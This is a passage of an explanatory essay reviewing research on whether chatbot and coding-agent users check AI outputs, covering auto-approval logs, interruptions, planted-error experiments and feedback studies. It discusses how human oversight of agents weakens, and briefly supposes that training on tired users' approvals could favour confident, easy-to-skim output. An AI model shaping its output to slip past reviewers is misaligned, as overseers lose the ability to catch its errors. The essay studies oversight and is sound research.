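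Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary website, meaning one that wasn't an AI tool, on every one of the six questions, 63 never opened any, and 54 did so on only some questions. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking conditionally, for example when an answer sounded wrong. At least 61 of those 115 must have opened ordinary websites on every question or on none. They may have had real conditions for checking that were always or never met because the six questions were similar.

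Yazan and colleagues then modelled three behaviours separately. The coefficients mean the same as in the workplace survey, except that trust and perceived difficulty are in standard deviations. An asterisk marks statistically significant coefficients.

| Behaviour | Trust in chatbots | How hard the person thought the question was for the chatbot | Whether the chatbot's answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
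| Opened an ordinary website | −2.72* | 0.41* | 0.02 |
| Consulted another AI source | −1.18* | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| Sent the chatbot a message | 0.99* | 0.23 | −0.20 |

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which gives no independent feedback on whether its answers are correct. With each additional standard deviation of trust, the odds of opening a website were about one-fifteenth as high (coefficient −2.72). However, that figure compares people who are alike in all other personal respects, and those other differences were very large. For people picked at random, a standard approximation gives odds a little under half as high, which is still a large difference.

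Whether an answer was right had no detectable effect on checking. Participants apparently could not tell which answers needed it, which is a failure of discrimination. However, the researchers had made this difficult by editing right and wrong answers to look alike, and the six trivia questions varied little. Differences between people were bound to seem large by comparison, and they might matter less over a normal week in which someone asks for both a recipe and tax advice.

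Overreliance persisted even though people could search with one click. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were more likely to choose its answer (coefficient 0.71) and less likely to get the question right (−0.37). Trust improved accuracy when the chatbot was right (0.54), so the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out across all questions, as one would expect if trust makes people follow a chatbot without helping them tell when they should. The warm tone did not change how often people checked, but it made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

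More surprisingly, the number of ordinary websites a person visited had no relation to accuracy, on right answers, wrong answers or both together. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but not specifically on the questions where they consulted more of them, so they may just be more capable searchers. By this measure, people who never opened a website were no less accurate for it. That may well be true only of questions on which websites contradict one another, but a decline in checking matters only if the checks would have worked.

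### Trust, but not time

Yazan and colleagues don't report whether regular chatbot users checked less in this experiment, because they left frequency of use out of their models, where it overlapped with trust and with knowledge of AI. Participants who used chatbots more often did trust them more (a correlation of 0.33), which fits the first step of the argument that regular use increases trust and trust stops people from checking. But those two links don't establish that regular users check less. Frequency of use explains only about a tenth of the variation in trust, and frequent users could still check as much as anyone else.

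Frequent users also reported knowing more AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token" (a correlation of 0.41), which favours the learning view. People who knew these terms did not check more, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. Regular use may therefore go with both more trust, which hurts users when the chatbot is wrong, and more knowledge, which helps them. It is unclear from the study which effect is larger.

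Yazan and colleagues describe trust as a prior attitude, but they measured it after the six questions. Although the questionnaire was about AI chatbots in general, anyone who had just checked a chatbot that was wrong half the time would have had good reason to give chatbots a lower rating. One participant explained their distrust by saying that the chatbots had been "mostly wrong". Some of the association between distrust and checking may therefore arise because checking lowered trust.

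The experiment also did not recreate the conditions in which complacency should develop. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after repeated exposure to automation that had worked correctly. They distinguished incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, which exposes complacency. The chatbot's errors began within the first few questions, so participants never saw a long run of correct answers. Their visits to outside sources did not decline between the first question and the sixth, but a session of about 20 minutes is weak evidence about months of use.

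The sample is biased, because most people who started the survey quit when they learned that they had to install the extension, and those who agreed may be unusual. Some participants may also have searched in another window, where the extension could not detect it.

### Telling complacency from good judgement

A fall in checking over time would not show that users had become careless, because sensible users of a reliable model would also check less. This applies whether the fall appears in a survey, in browsing logs or in the settings of coding agents, which experienced users more often let act without approval. If users have become careless, they should fail to check more when the model gets worse.

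To test this view, researchers could give new users an assistant for several months, keep its error rate and the stakes of the work constant, and record when users check its answers, inside and outside the conversation. They would then raise the error rate, say from 2% to 15%, without announcing it. If the view is correct, users' checking will fall during the first phase below the level that the error rate and the stakes justify. After the increase, these users will accept more of the wrong answers than newcomers given the same ones.

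Even a perfectly rational user would miss the first few errors of the second phase, because someone who has seen hundreds of good answers has sound reasons to expect another. Poor performance at the very start would therefore not be enough to show complacency. The evidence would have to come from how users behave after they discover some of the errors. A user with good judgement would start checking again and continue for as long as the errors did, whereas a complacent one would go on as before, or check for a day or two and then stop.

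To find out whether calibration had also suffered, the researchers would need to ask people throughout how often they thought the assistant was wrong. Suppose that, late in the second phase, a user who no longer checks puts the error rate at 2%. That belief is badly out of date, so their calibration has eroded along with their checking. If they instead say 15% and still don't check, they know how unreliable the assistant is, and correcting their beliefs would not help.

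## The view that experienced users check differently rather than less

The third view is that experienced users still check, but at different moments and by different means. A programmer who is new to coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves, will probably read each command before allowing it. A few months later, the same programmer lets the agent run, glances at its progress, stops it when it heads the wrong way and tests the finished program. On this view, someone who counted approvals would wrongly conclude that the programmer had almost stopped checking.

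The argument for this view starts with users' limited attention. A programmer who approves 100 of an agent's commands at six seconds each spends ten minutes, mostly on harmless commands such as listing the files in a folder. The programmer could instead spend that time on the few changes that might break something, but only if they can tell fairly well which changes those are. Most of the evidence is about how people supervise agents, and much less is about whether they catch the errors.

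### More auto-approval and more interruptions

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses logs from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

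Experienced users interrupted Claude more often than newcomers did, which suggests they had not simply stopped paying attention. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.) Anthropic concludes that newcomers supervise by approving actions in advance, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. The study does not measure calibration, because it recorded users' behaviour without asking how reliable they thought Claude was.

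Approving every action may always have been a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but someone who has clicked "yes" dozens of times may not read the next one. If so, users who switch to auto-approval lose little oversight. The February figures describe users who had to choose auto-approval themselves. Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets Claude work longer without interruption, the default on several plans, so a similar comparison today would partly measure Anthropic's choice of default.

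The apparent reasons for interruptions are less clear evidence of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had received enough help to go on alone. Only the first group looks much like catching errors, and it also includes information that the user had forgotten to provide. Claude inferred the reasons from each session, and Anthropic did not break them down by users' experience. The extra interruptions by experienced users could therefore be corrections, impatience or both.

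### Why interruptions can rise without more vigilance

A user who approves each action can stop Claude by refusing one. A user who has turned on auto-approval can only interrupt. As more people turn it on, interruptions should therefore rise even if nobody watches more closely:

> rise in interruptions due to the setting = rise in the share using auto-approval × difference in interruption rates between the two settings

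Suppose people interrupt in 1% of turns when they approve each action and in 21% when they use auto-approval, however experienced they are. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, the average interruption rate is 5% when 20% of sessions use auto-approval and 9% when 40% do. This would account for the whole rise in Anthropic's data without any change in vigilance. If the difference between the settings were 10 points instead of 20, it would explain half the rise. Comparing new and experienced users within each setting would show how much of the rise is not explained by the choice of setting.

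The rise in interruptions may overstate how much more often experienced users stop Claude, because those who switch to auto-approval no longer refuse individual actions. If people independently refuse 3% of approval prompts, and a turn contains four prompts, they will refuse at least one in about 11% of turns. When auto-approval's share of sessions rises by 20 points, the share of turns with a refusal therefore falls by about 2 points on average. That offsets roughly half the 4-point gain in interruptions, unless Anthropic's interruption figures already include refusals.

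Turn length also matters, because a longer turn offers more chances to interrupt. In its June study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that each prompt led to about 5 actions in sessions by novices at the task and about 12 in sessions by experts. If new and experienced users differed by as much, new users' interruption rate of 5% of turns would equal 1 interruption per 100 actions, and experienced users' 9% would equal 0.75. This only illustrates how large the effect could be, because expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the tool. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which naturally need more human input.

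Selection is a further problem. Anthropic's study, published on 18 February 2026, included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. A person would have to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time. Such heavy users may have preferred from the start to let Claude run.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. That could be too little supervision or plenty, depending on how often Claude makes serious mistakes. If it makes one in 10% of turns, users who interrupt 9% of turns could be catching nearly all of the mistakes or none of them, and the logs do not show which.

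In other agents built on Claude, people were also less involved in harder tasks, with some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work, although its data did not show how experienced these users were. If the first explanation is right, people change how they supervise partly because they can't practically approve every step, whether or not the new way works as well.

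### Less questioning of finished-looking work

People also check differently depending on what a chatbot produces. In its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January. It used a classifier to look for 11 behaviours it considers signs of skilled use, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. About 12% of the conversations produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

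In those conversations, users gave more direction. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. The drop in questioning is more surprising because these users also refined the work more often, and across the whole sample, users who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not.

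One explanation is that polished work looks finished, so people see less reason to question it. Another is that some artifacts, such as a page design, contain few facts to check. People may also check the work outside the chat. A user who asks for a small web application can open it and press the buttons, and one who asks for a report can send it to a colleague. Neither check appears in the conversation, so the figures measure only questioning in the chat, which may fall while total checking stays the same or rises.

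Anthropic's comparison of conversations with and without artifacts doesn't show how checking changes with experience, because it didn't separate new users from experienced ones and all the conversations came from a single week. Anthropic said it planned to compare those two groups later. Its June study of Claude Code does not make that comparison, because it groups people by how much they appear to know about the task. The Economic Index links longer use with more successful conversations, but that result doesn't show whether people checked.

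### Why users of agents relax their oversight

Two studies from October 2026 asked people why they turned on auto-approval, which logs cannot show. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions and oversight.

Many respondents described the mixture of methods that this view predicts. They could choose more than one answer, and 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary. About half checked the result at the end, and about half restricted the agent in advance, for example by putting certain folders off-limits. Forty percent let agents run with little active monitoring. Since 69% and 40% add up to more than 100%, at least ten people must do both, presumably on different tasks.

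They also said they paid attention to risk. When an agent asked to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, 77% checked the request more carefully, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Some interviewees relaxed because the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. Skipping approvals there can be sensible even if the agent makes many mistakes.

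Other reasons had less to do with judgement. A third of the respondents had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 42% sometimes skimped on reading the agent's displayed reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, would test and ship the code without reading it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than a preference. The same could be true of someone who switches to auto-approval after weeks of approving requests manually.

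These answers come from volunteers describing their own behaviour at one point in time. The researchers suspect that they underestimate the share of people who have become less careful, and nobody measured whether the agents deserved more scrutiny. Still, the answers suggest that not every move away from step-by-step approval is a change of strategy. About 32% of respondents said they stepped back once an agent had performed reliably. That could be a reasonable response to evidence or the start of complacency, depending on what they continued to check.

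*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the other study, found a similar mixture in interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. Several deliberately checked less when the stakes were low. Others kept answering the agent's messages without thinking about the work, replying "yes", "no" or that something had failed and needed fixing. Some users had noticed that they were paying less attention, but others realised it only when something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. A person who interrupts and corrects an agent may therefore look more attentive than they are.

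### Programmers who checked and still missed the error

To see whether people's checks worked, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the last two it contained a hidden defect that the tests didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

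In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not expose the problem. A participant had to test how the code handled refunds, for example by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

In 65 of the 71 usable attempts at tasks with hidden defects, participants went beyond the required tests by rerunning code, asking the agent to check its work or evaluating it in some other way. They fixed the defect in only 28. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the final solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to which solutions were wrong, although confidence in work done with the agent is not quite the same as a belief about the agent's reliability.

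People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at fixing hidden defects than those who seldom did. Knowledge of the programming language Python did make a difference, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience with agents, but the result counts against the idea that heavy users learn to supervise well just by using the tool.

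The changes in participants during the session are more encouraging. They worked in two rounds of three tasks, and between rounds the researchers showed them which of their first three solutions had passed.

| Stage reached on tasks with a hidden defect | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
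| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

People checked just as often in both rounds, but recognised and fixed many more defects in the second. Only the rises in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant. This is the clearest example of people checking better without checking more. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap, which would matter less outside a laboratory. Participants had also received ground-truth feedback on their own work within minutes. Even then, their average confidence on these tasks barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.09, so their checking improved more than their sense of when they had succeeded.

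Seeing a failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a task with failed tests, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits the expectation that complacency returns after a success, but only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

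The experiment also casts doubt on activity as a measure of attention. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing in attempts where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it. They may have spent that time reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. In Claude Code's logs, such reading would not count as intervening, but stopping Claude out of impatience would.

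### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that watching and intervening is much harder than it sounds. A person supervising an agent has to follow its plan, anticipate side effects and judge each important step, while the agent produces text and actions faster than anyone can read them. They also apply Bainbridge's warning about lost practice to agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the person may no longer understand the situation well enough to step in when something unusual happens.

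On this account, the shift from approving each action to watching is part of the problem. Both sides expect experienced users to approve actions one by one less often, but they disagree about whether those users can still notice and correct mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may count users' approvals as successes when training new models. If tired people approve whatever looks convincing, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

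They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be difficult, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt. The paper makes an argument and proposes remedies but has no new data on users. The participants who caught nearly twice as many defects in their second round did adapt, although they had the advantage of seeing their results.

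Mitchell and colleagues propose several signs that someone's attention is waning. Most of them have an innocent explanation as well:

| Proposed sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer has learned to read the agent's work faster |
| Reviews don't get longer as the work becomes more complex | Reliable automated tests cover the complex parts |
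| The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less | The agent has improved |
| The reviewer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise | The agent has already provided it |
| The reviewer misses errors planted as a test | The planted errors don't resemble the agent's real ones |

Anthropic's data show that the rate at which users disagree with an agent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent was wrong. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled, so the drop in interventions may reflect fewer errors rather than less attention. Among users in general, interruptions rose with experience, which could reflect closer attention or the switch to auto-approval.

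An employer can plant errors to find out whether faster reviewers still catch mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each cut their average review from 60 seconds to 20 and still approve about 95% of changes. Their employer had planted 20 errors among 1,000 changes before the reviews got shorter, and plants another 20 of similar difficulty afterwards. One reviewer catches 16 in each period and has simply become faster. The other goes from 16 to 6 and has stopped looking closely, which review times and approval rates alone would not have revealed. To measure calibration as well, the employer would have to ask both reviewers how many of the agent's changes they thought were wrong.

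Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring has drawbacks. Employers could use the records to judge workers' performance, and workers may learn to score well on the measure instead of doing the job well. A reviewer who knows that a manager is timing reviews can leave the window open longer without reading any more of the code. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, but someone has to remove the ones that reviewers miss before they cause damage.

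## Whether users find out when an answer was wrong

Ordinary chatbot users discover that an answer was wrong only if they already know the subject or if something outside the conversation contradicts it, such as a program that crashes or a colleague who knows better. They have no list of errors to check against, as an employer does after planting errors to test a reviewer. Without any ground-truth feedback, someone who has read 100 answers still doesn't know how many were right.

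People learn from experience by comparing what they expected with what happened. If a user expects an answer to be correct and never finds out that it was wrong, they remember the error as a success, and the model seems more reliable than it is.

Conversation logs give only a rough idea of how often errors go unnoticed. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. It labeled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. The 79% figure is probably too high as an estimate of unnoticed errors, because most of the conversations consisted of one request and one reply, which left the user no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations the figure was 50%. Some users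 may also have noticed the failure and left without comment.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single requests to newer models. The models failed much less often, and most of their failures were still invisible. But no user read the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them.

### Four experiments with and without feedback

Experiments can control both how often a model is right and whether people find out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Each participant answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

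The researchers told the adviser, usually a language model, which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The main result, how often participants switched to the model's answer in that last conversation, measures reliance rather than calibration.

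| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Model had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (participant unsure of last answer) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (participant unsure of last answer) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (participant sure of last answer, and correct) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (participant sure of last answer, and correct) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
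| 4 (participant usually sure of last answer) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation. They felt very unsure about the last question, with an average confidence of 21%. The researchers estimated that people that unsure would switch answers about 40% of the time by chance, but students who had just seen the model get four questions wrong still switched 61% of the time. These students knew the model was unreliable. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often it said incorrect things, they rated it 5.6, compared with 3.0 from students whose model had always been right.

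The second experiment repeated this with 128 students and no feedback. The model's accuracy now made no difference to whether students followed it. They still had some sense of its accuracy, since they judged that the always-right model was wrong somewhat less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 for both).

Those two experiments took place at different times, so the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder, because the model had to talk each student out of the correct answer they had been most confident in (95% on average). With feedback, the model succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right on earlier questions and 21% if it had been consistently wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

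That 10-point difference is not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that people prefer an unreliable model. With roughly 50 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 10-point advantage for the helpful model to a 30-point advantage for the unhelpful one. Even a 10-point advantage for the helpful model would be far smaller than the 46-point advantage it had with feedback.

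About half the students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint from the model instead of having a conversation. They switched much less often, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from the helpful model and 6% followed one from the unhelpful model. Without feedback, 19% and 16% did. People seem to learn from feedback how much a source's advice is worth, whether or not they have talked with it.

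Feedback also did some harm. With feedback, 67% of those using the helpful model gave up a correct answer for its false one, almost twice the share who did so without feedback. Their trust was reasonable after four correct answers, but it made the wrong fifth answer harder to resist. Accurate feedback on past answers can therefore make people complacent and lead them to accept a usually reliable model's mistakes.

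### Whether trust is only ever lost

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, with feedback in every case. At the first disagreement, before the adviser had any track record, people switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. By the last conversation, people whose GPT-5 had always been right switched 90% of the time, a rise too small to be statistically significant. Those whose GPT-5 had been right half the time switched 55% of the time. A good record made no clear difference to how often people switched to a human adviser's answer, though human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't believe or understand.

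Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The high starting point is well supported, at least for questions like these, but good experiences may also increase trust. The researchers point out that GPT-5 was usually right in the first disagreements but only half the time in the last, and that people are easier to convince of true answers. When they compared only cases where GPT-5 was equally likely to be right, a helpful record raised its success at convincing people from 74% to 90%. The third experiment also suggests that people rely more on a model once they have seen it succeed.

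### What five short conversations leave out

Participants had five conversations in a single sitting, which averaged just over a minute each in the first experiment. They earned nothing extra for correct answers. The questions were so hard that students initially got about half of them right, about what guessing would achieve. A chatbot user with months of practice, a familiar subject and something at stake might learn more.

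The models also had instructions to defend the assigned answer, and they openly gave it up in only 8% of the conversations where it was false. A real chatbot's errors, by contrast, are mostly unintended, and it may withdraw an answer when a user objects.

The experiments also removed a clue that people normally have. Someone who is usually right about their own field can judge a chatbot by how often it agrees with them there. But the researchers chose two questions that each participant had answered correctly and two that they had answered wrongly, all with high confidence. A model that was always right and one that was always wrong would therefore each agree with the participant twice and disagree twice, so without feedback their records looked the same. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of feedback, but the results may understate how well an accountant can judge a chatbot by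 asking it about accounting.

People resisted some false arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, among students who received no feedback and disagreed with the model, 81% switched to its answer when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted false answers did not become more sceptical of the model later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. Their caution was partly justified, because across the experiments 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

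### What people can learn from immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, came closer to measuring calibration. They asked 200 people to judge 50 times whether an AI was right, given only its prediction about a display of moving dots and its stated confidence. The AI was right half the time. Participants learned immediately whether each judgement was correct and earned a cent if it was. The study varied how the AI's stated confidence related to whether it was right.

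| The AI's stated confidence | Best rule for the participant | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Believe it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Believe it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Believe it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People easily learned to discount an overconfident AI or give more credit to an underconfident one, and their calibration and discrimination both improved. A reversed confidence signal was much harder to learn. Among people who received it, 44% never got above 60% correct in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

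Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which people convert the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate that it is right:

> log odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log odds of its stated confidence

After each round, people adjust both baseline trust and sensitivity:

> change in baseline trust = learning rate × (outcome − estimate)
>
> change in sensitivity = learning rate × (outcome − estimate) × log odds of stated confidence

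The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. A typical participant starts with baseline trust of 0.60 and sensitivity of 0.69. When the AI states 70% confidence, this person believes it has a 77% chance of being right. If the AI turns out to be wrong, and both learning rates are 0.2, the person will estimate 72% the next time it states 70% confidence. To learn a reversed signal, where higher confidence means the AI is less likely to be right, the person's sensitivity has to fall below zero, and many people's learning rates were too low for that. Without feedback there is no outcome to learn from, so baseline trust and sensitivity don't change.

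The task was far easier to learn from than a chatbot conversation. The AI's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have scored 97%. Chatbots rarely give a percentage, so users must judge answers by their wording, which may be only weakly related to accuracy.

Even after learning whether an AI's answer was right, people often report the same confidence in the AI as before. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in *The Belief Update Gate* in which 240 people used AI help on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, their estimate did not change.

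That looks like a failure to learn, but some of it may be rounding. The analysis uses a Bayesian benchmark in which a prior belief counts as a certain number of past observations:

> updated belief = (prior weight × prior belief + successes seen) ÷ (prior weight + successes and failures seen)

Suppose a user believes that an AI is right 80% of the time and gives this belief the weight of 10 observations. One more success should raise it to 82%, and one failure should lower it to 73%. Someone who answers in steps of five points would not report the first change but should report the second. People were more likely to revise their estimate when the outcome differed more from what they expected. When they revised it, the size of the change was on average close to the benchmark. Biswas and colleagues caution that unchanged answers could reflect stubbornness, small changes that people didn't report,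 or fatigue.

### Beliefs that nothing corrects

An experiment from July 2026 shows that people without feedback can also trust an AI too little. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an image classifier's prediction of whether the person was over 21 and could revise their estimate. They went on to the next photograph without learning the person's age.

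The classifier was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time on their own and 66% after seeing its advice, so most would have done better by always following it. Neither their accuracy nor the way they used the advice showed a clear trend over the rounds. At the end, participants guessed how often the classifier had been right. Those who had received no information about its accuracy guessed 67% on average, which was 9 points too low. Individual guesses were off by 18 points on average. The other participants had read at the start that it was about 76% accurate, but their average guess was 68%.

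Kovach and colleagues asked for this estimate only once, so they could not show whether anyone's belief about the classifier had changed. But people still held inaccurate beliefs after 160 rounds of practice. Participants in the two studies erred in opposite directions, perhaps because the classifier gave only a recommendation, while the models in the other study gave arguments for their answers. In both studies, exposure alone did little to correct these errors.

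Trust can also rise when nobody learns whether the model was right. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay in up to 30 minutes with help from GPT-4.1. They rated their trust in the model on a seven-point scale before starting and after each exchange. Trust rose by about 0.11 points per exchange, or roughly half a point over an average session of nearly five exchanges. Participants' confidence that they could write the essay alone fell at about the same rate.

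This was a change in trust, not calibration. About 77% of participants had stable trust, while 16% ended at least two points higher than they began. Those whose trust rose had started at an average of 4.0, compared with 6.0 for the stable group, who had little room to go higher. The rise may have been reasonable, since sceptics may have discovered that the model could produce usable paragraphs. But an essay has no single correct answer, so participants could find the help useful without learning whether the facts in it were true.

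### How selective checking hides errors

Users can find out whether answers are wrong by checking them, but they notice fewer errors when they check less. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and a check detects 80% of errors, a user who goes from checking half the answers to checking a tenth will notice 0.8 errors per 100 answers instead of 4. The model then seems five times as reliable, even though its error rate is the same.

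Some people may find few errors from the start. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, 22 of 63 participants said after a short session that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. They may have been more careful with real work, but anyone who did skip the checking would find almost none of the errors.

Users can correct for how much they check by counting errors per answer checked instead of per answer received, but only if they pick the answers to check at random. Most people would check the ones that look doubtful, which helps them catch errors but gives them a poor estimate of how common errors are. For example, if they check ten doubtful answers and three are wrong, they will find 2.4 of the three errors on average and may conclude that the model is wrong 24% of the time.

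Even random, perfect checks take a long time to reveal a modest difference. Suppose a user believes that a model's error rate is 5%, but it is really 10%. The number of checks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately:

> n = [(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 185

A user who asks ten questions a day and checks half the answers needs 37 days to complete 185 checks. One who checks a tenth needs about six months, by which time the company may have replaced the model. If each check detects only 80% of errors, the user needs about 235 checks instead of 185. Finding out whether an update has cut the error rate from 10% to 5% takes more checks, about 435 of each version, because the user has to estimate both rates.

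Luck affects people's informal impressions of a chatbot's accuracy as much as it affects a formal significance test. Large differences in accuracy are much easier to learn than small ones, and around a dozen checks are enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 30% one. Users who check a chatbot's answers on two kinds of task can therefore plausibly learn that it is much worse at one than the other, but they are unlikely to learn whether it is right 90% or 95% of the time.

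### Why distrustful users may stop learning

Someone who trusts a chatbot too much keeps using it and has more chances to discover its errors, but someone who trusts it too little may stop using it, and then nothing corrects their opinion.

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and everyone who tries it learns whether each of their first five answers was correct. Those who see at least two errors quit. About 26% of people will quit by chance alone, after seeing an average error rate of 45%. The others will have seen an average of only 11%, so at first they are too optimistic. If they continue to get feedback, their estimates will move towards the true 20%. Those who quit will go on believing that the chatbot is wrong nearly half the time, even if the company later releases a model that is right 96% of the time.

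Users can also quit using a chatbot for only some tasks. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a case may keep using it for emails but never ask it for citations again. That may be wise, but the lawyer will not find out if a later model becomes good at citations.

Most experiments cannot measure this effect. Jones and colleagues showed people in the feedback groups the correct answer whether or not they had followed the model, and Biswas and colleagues' participants learned how the AI had performed even when they hadn't used it. In everyday life, people who ignore a chatbot's advice often never learn whether it was right, and people who stop using the chatbot get no more advice to judge.

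### Fast and slow feedback

Some tasks reveal errors without any deliberate checking.

| Task | How an error may come to light | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Code that crashes | An error message | Seconds |
| Code that runs but calculates wrongly | A test of the right case, or a complaint | Minutes to months |
| A shop's opening hours | A locked door | Hours or days |
| A legal citation | Someone looks it up | Days, or never |
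| Career or diet advice | The outcome, which has many other causes | Months |
| An interpretation of history | Reading by other authors, who may disagree | Perhaps never |

Programmers are more likely than other users to find out that an answer was wrong, but only when the error stops the program from working. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the defects that the supplied tests didn't catch. They did better after finding out which of their earlier solutions had failed, which they would not have learned from seeing the code work.

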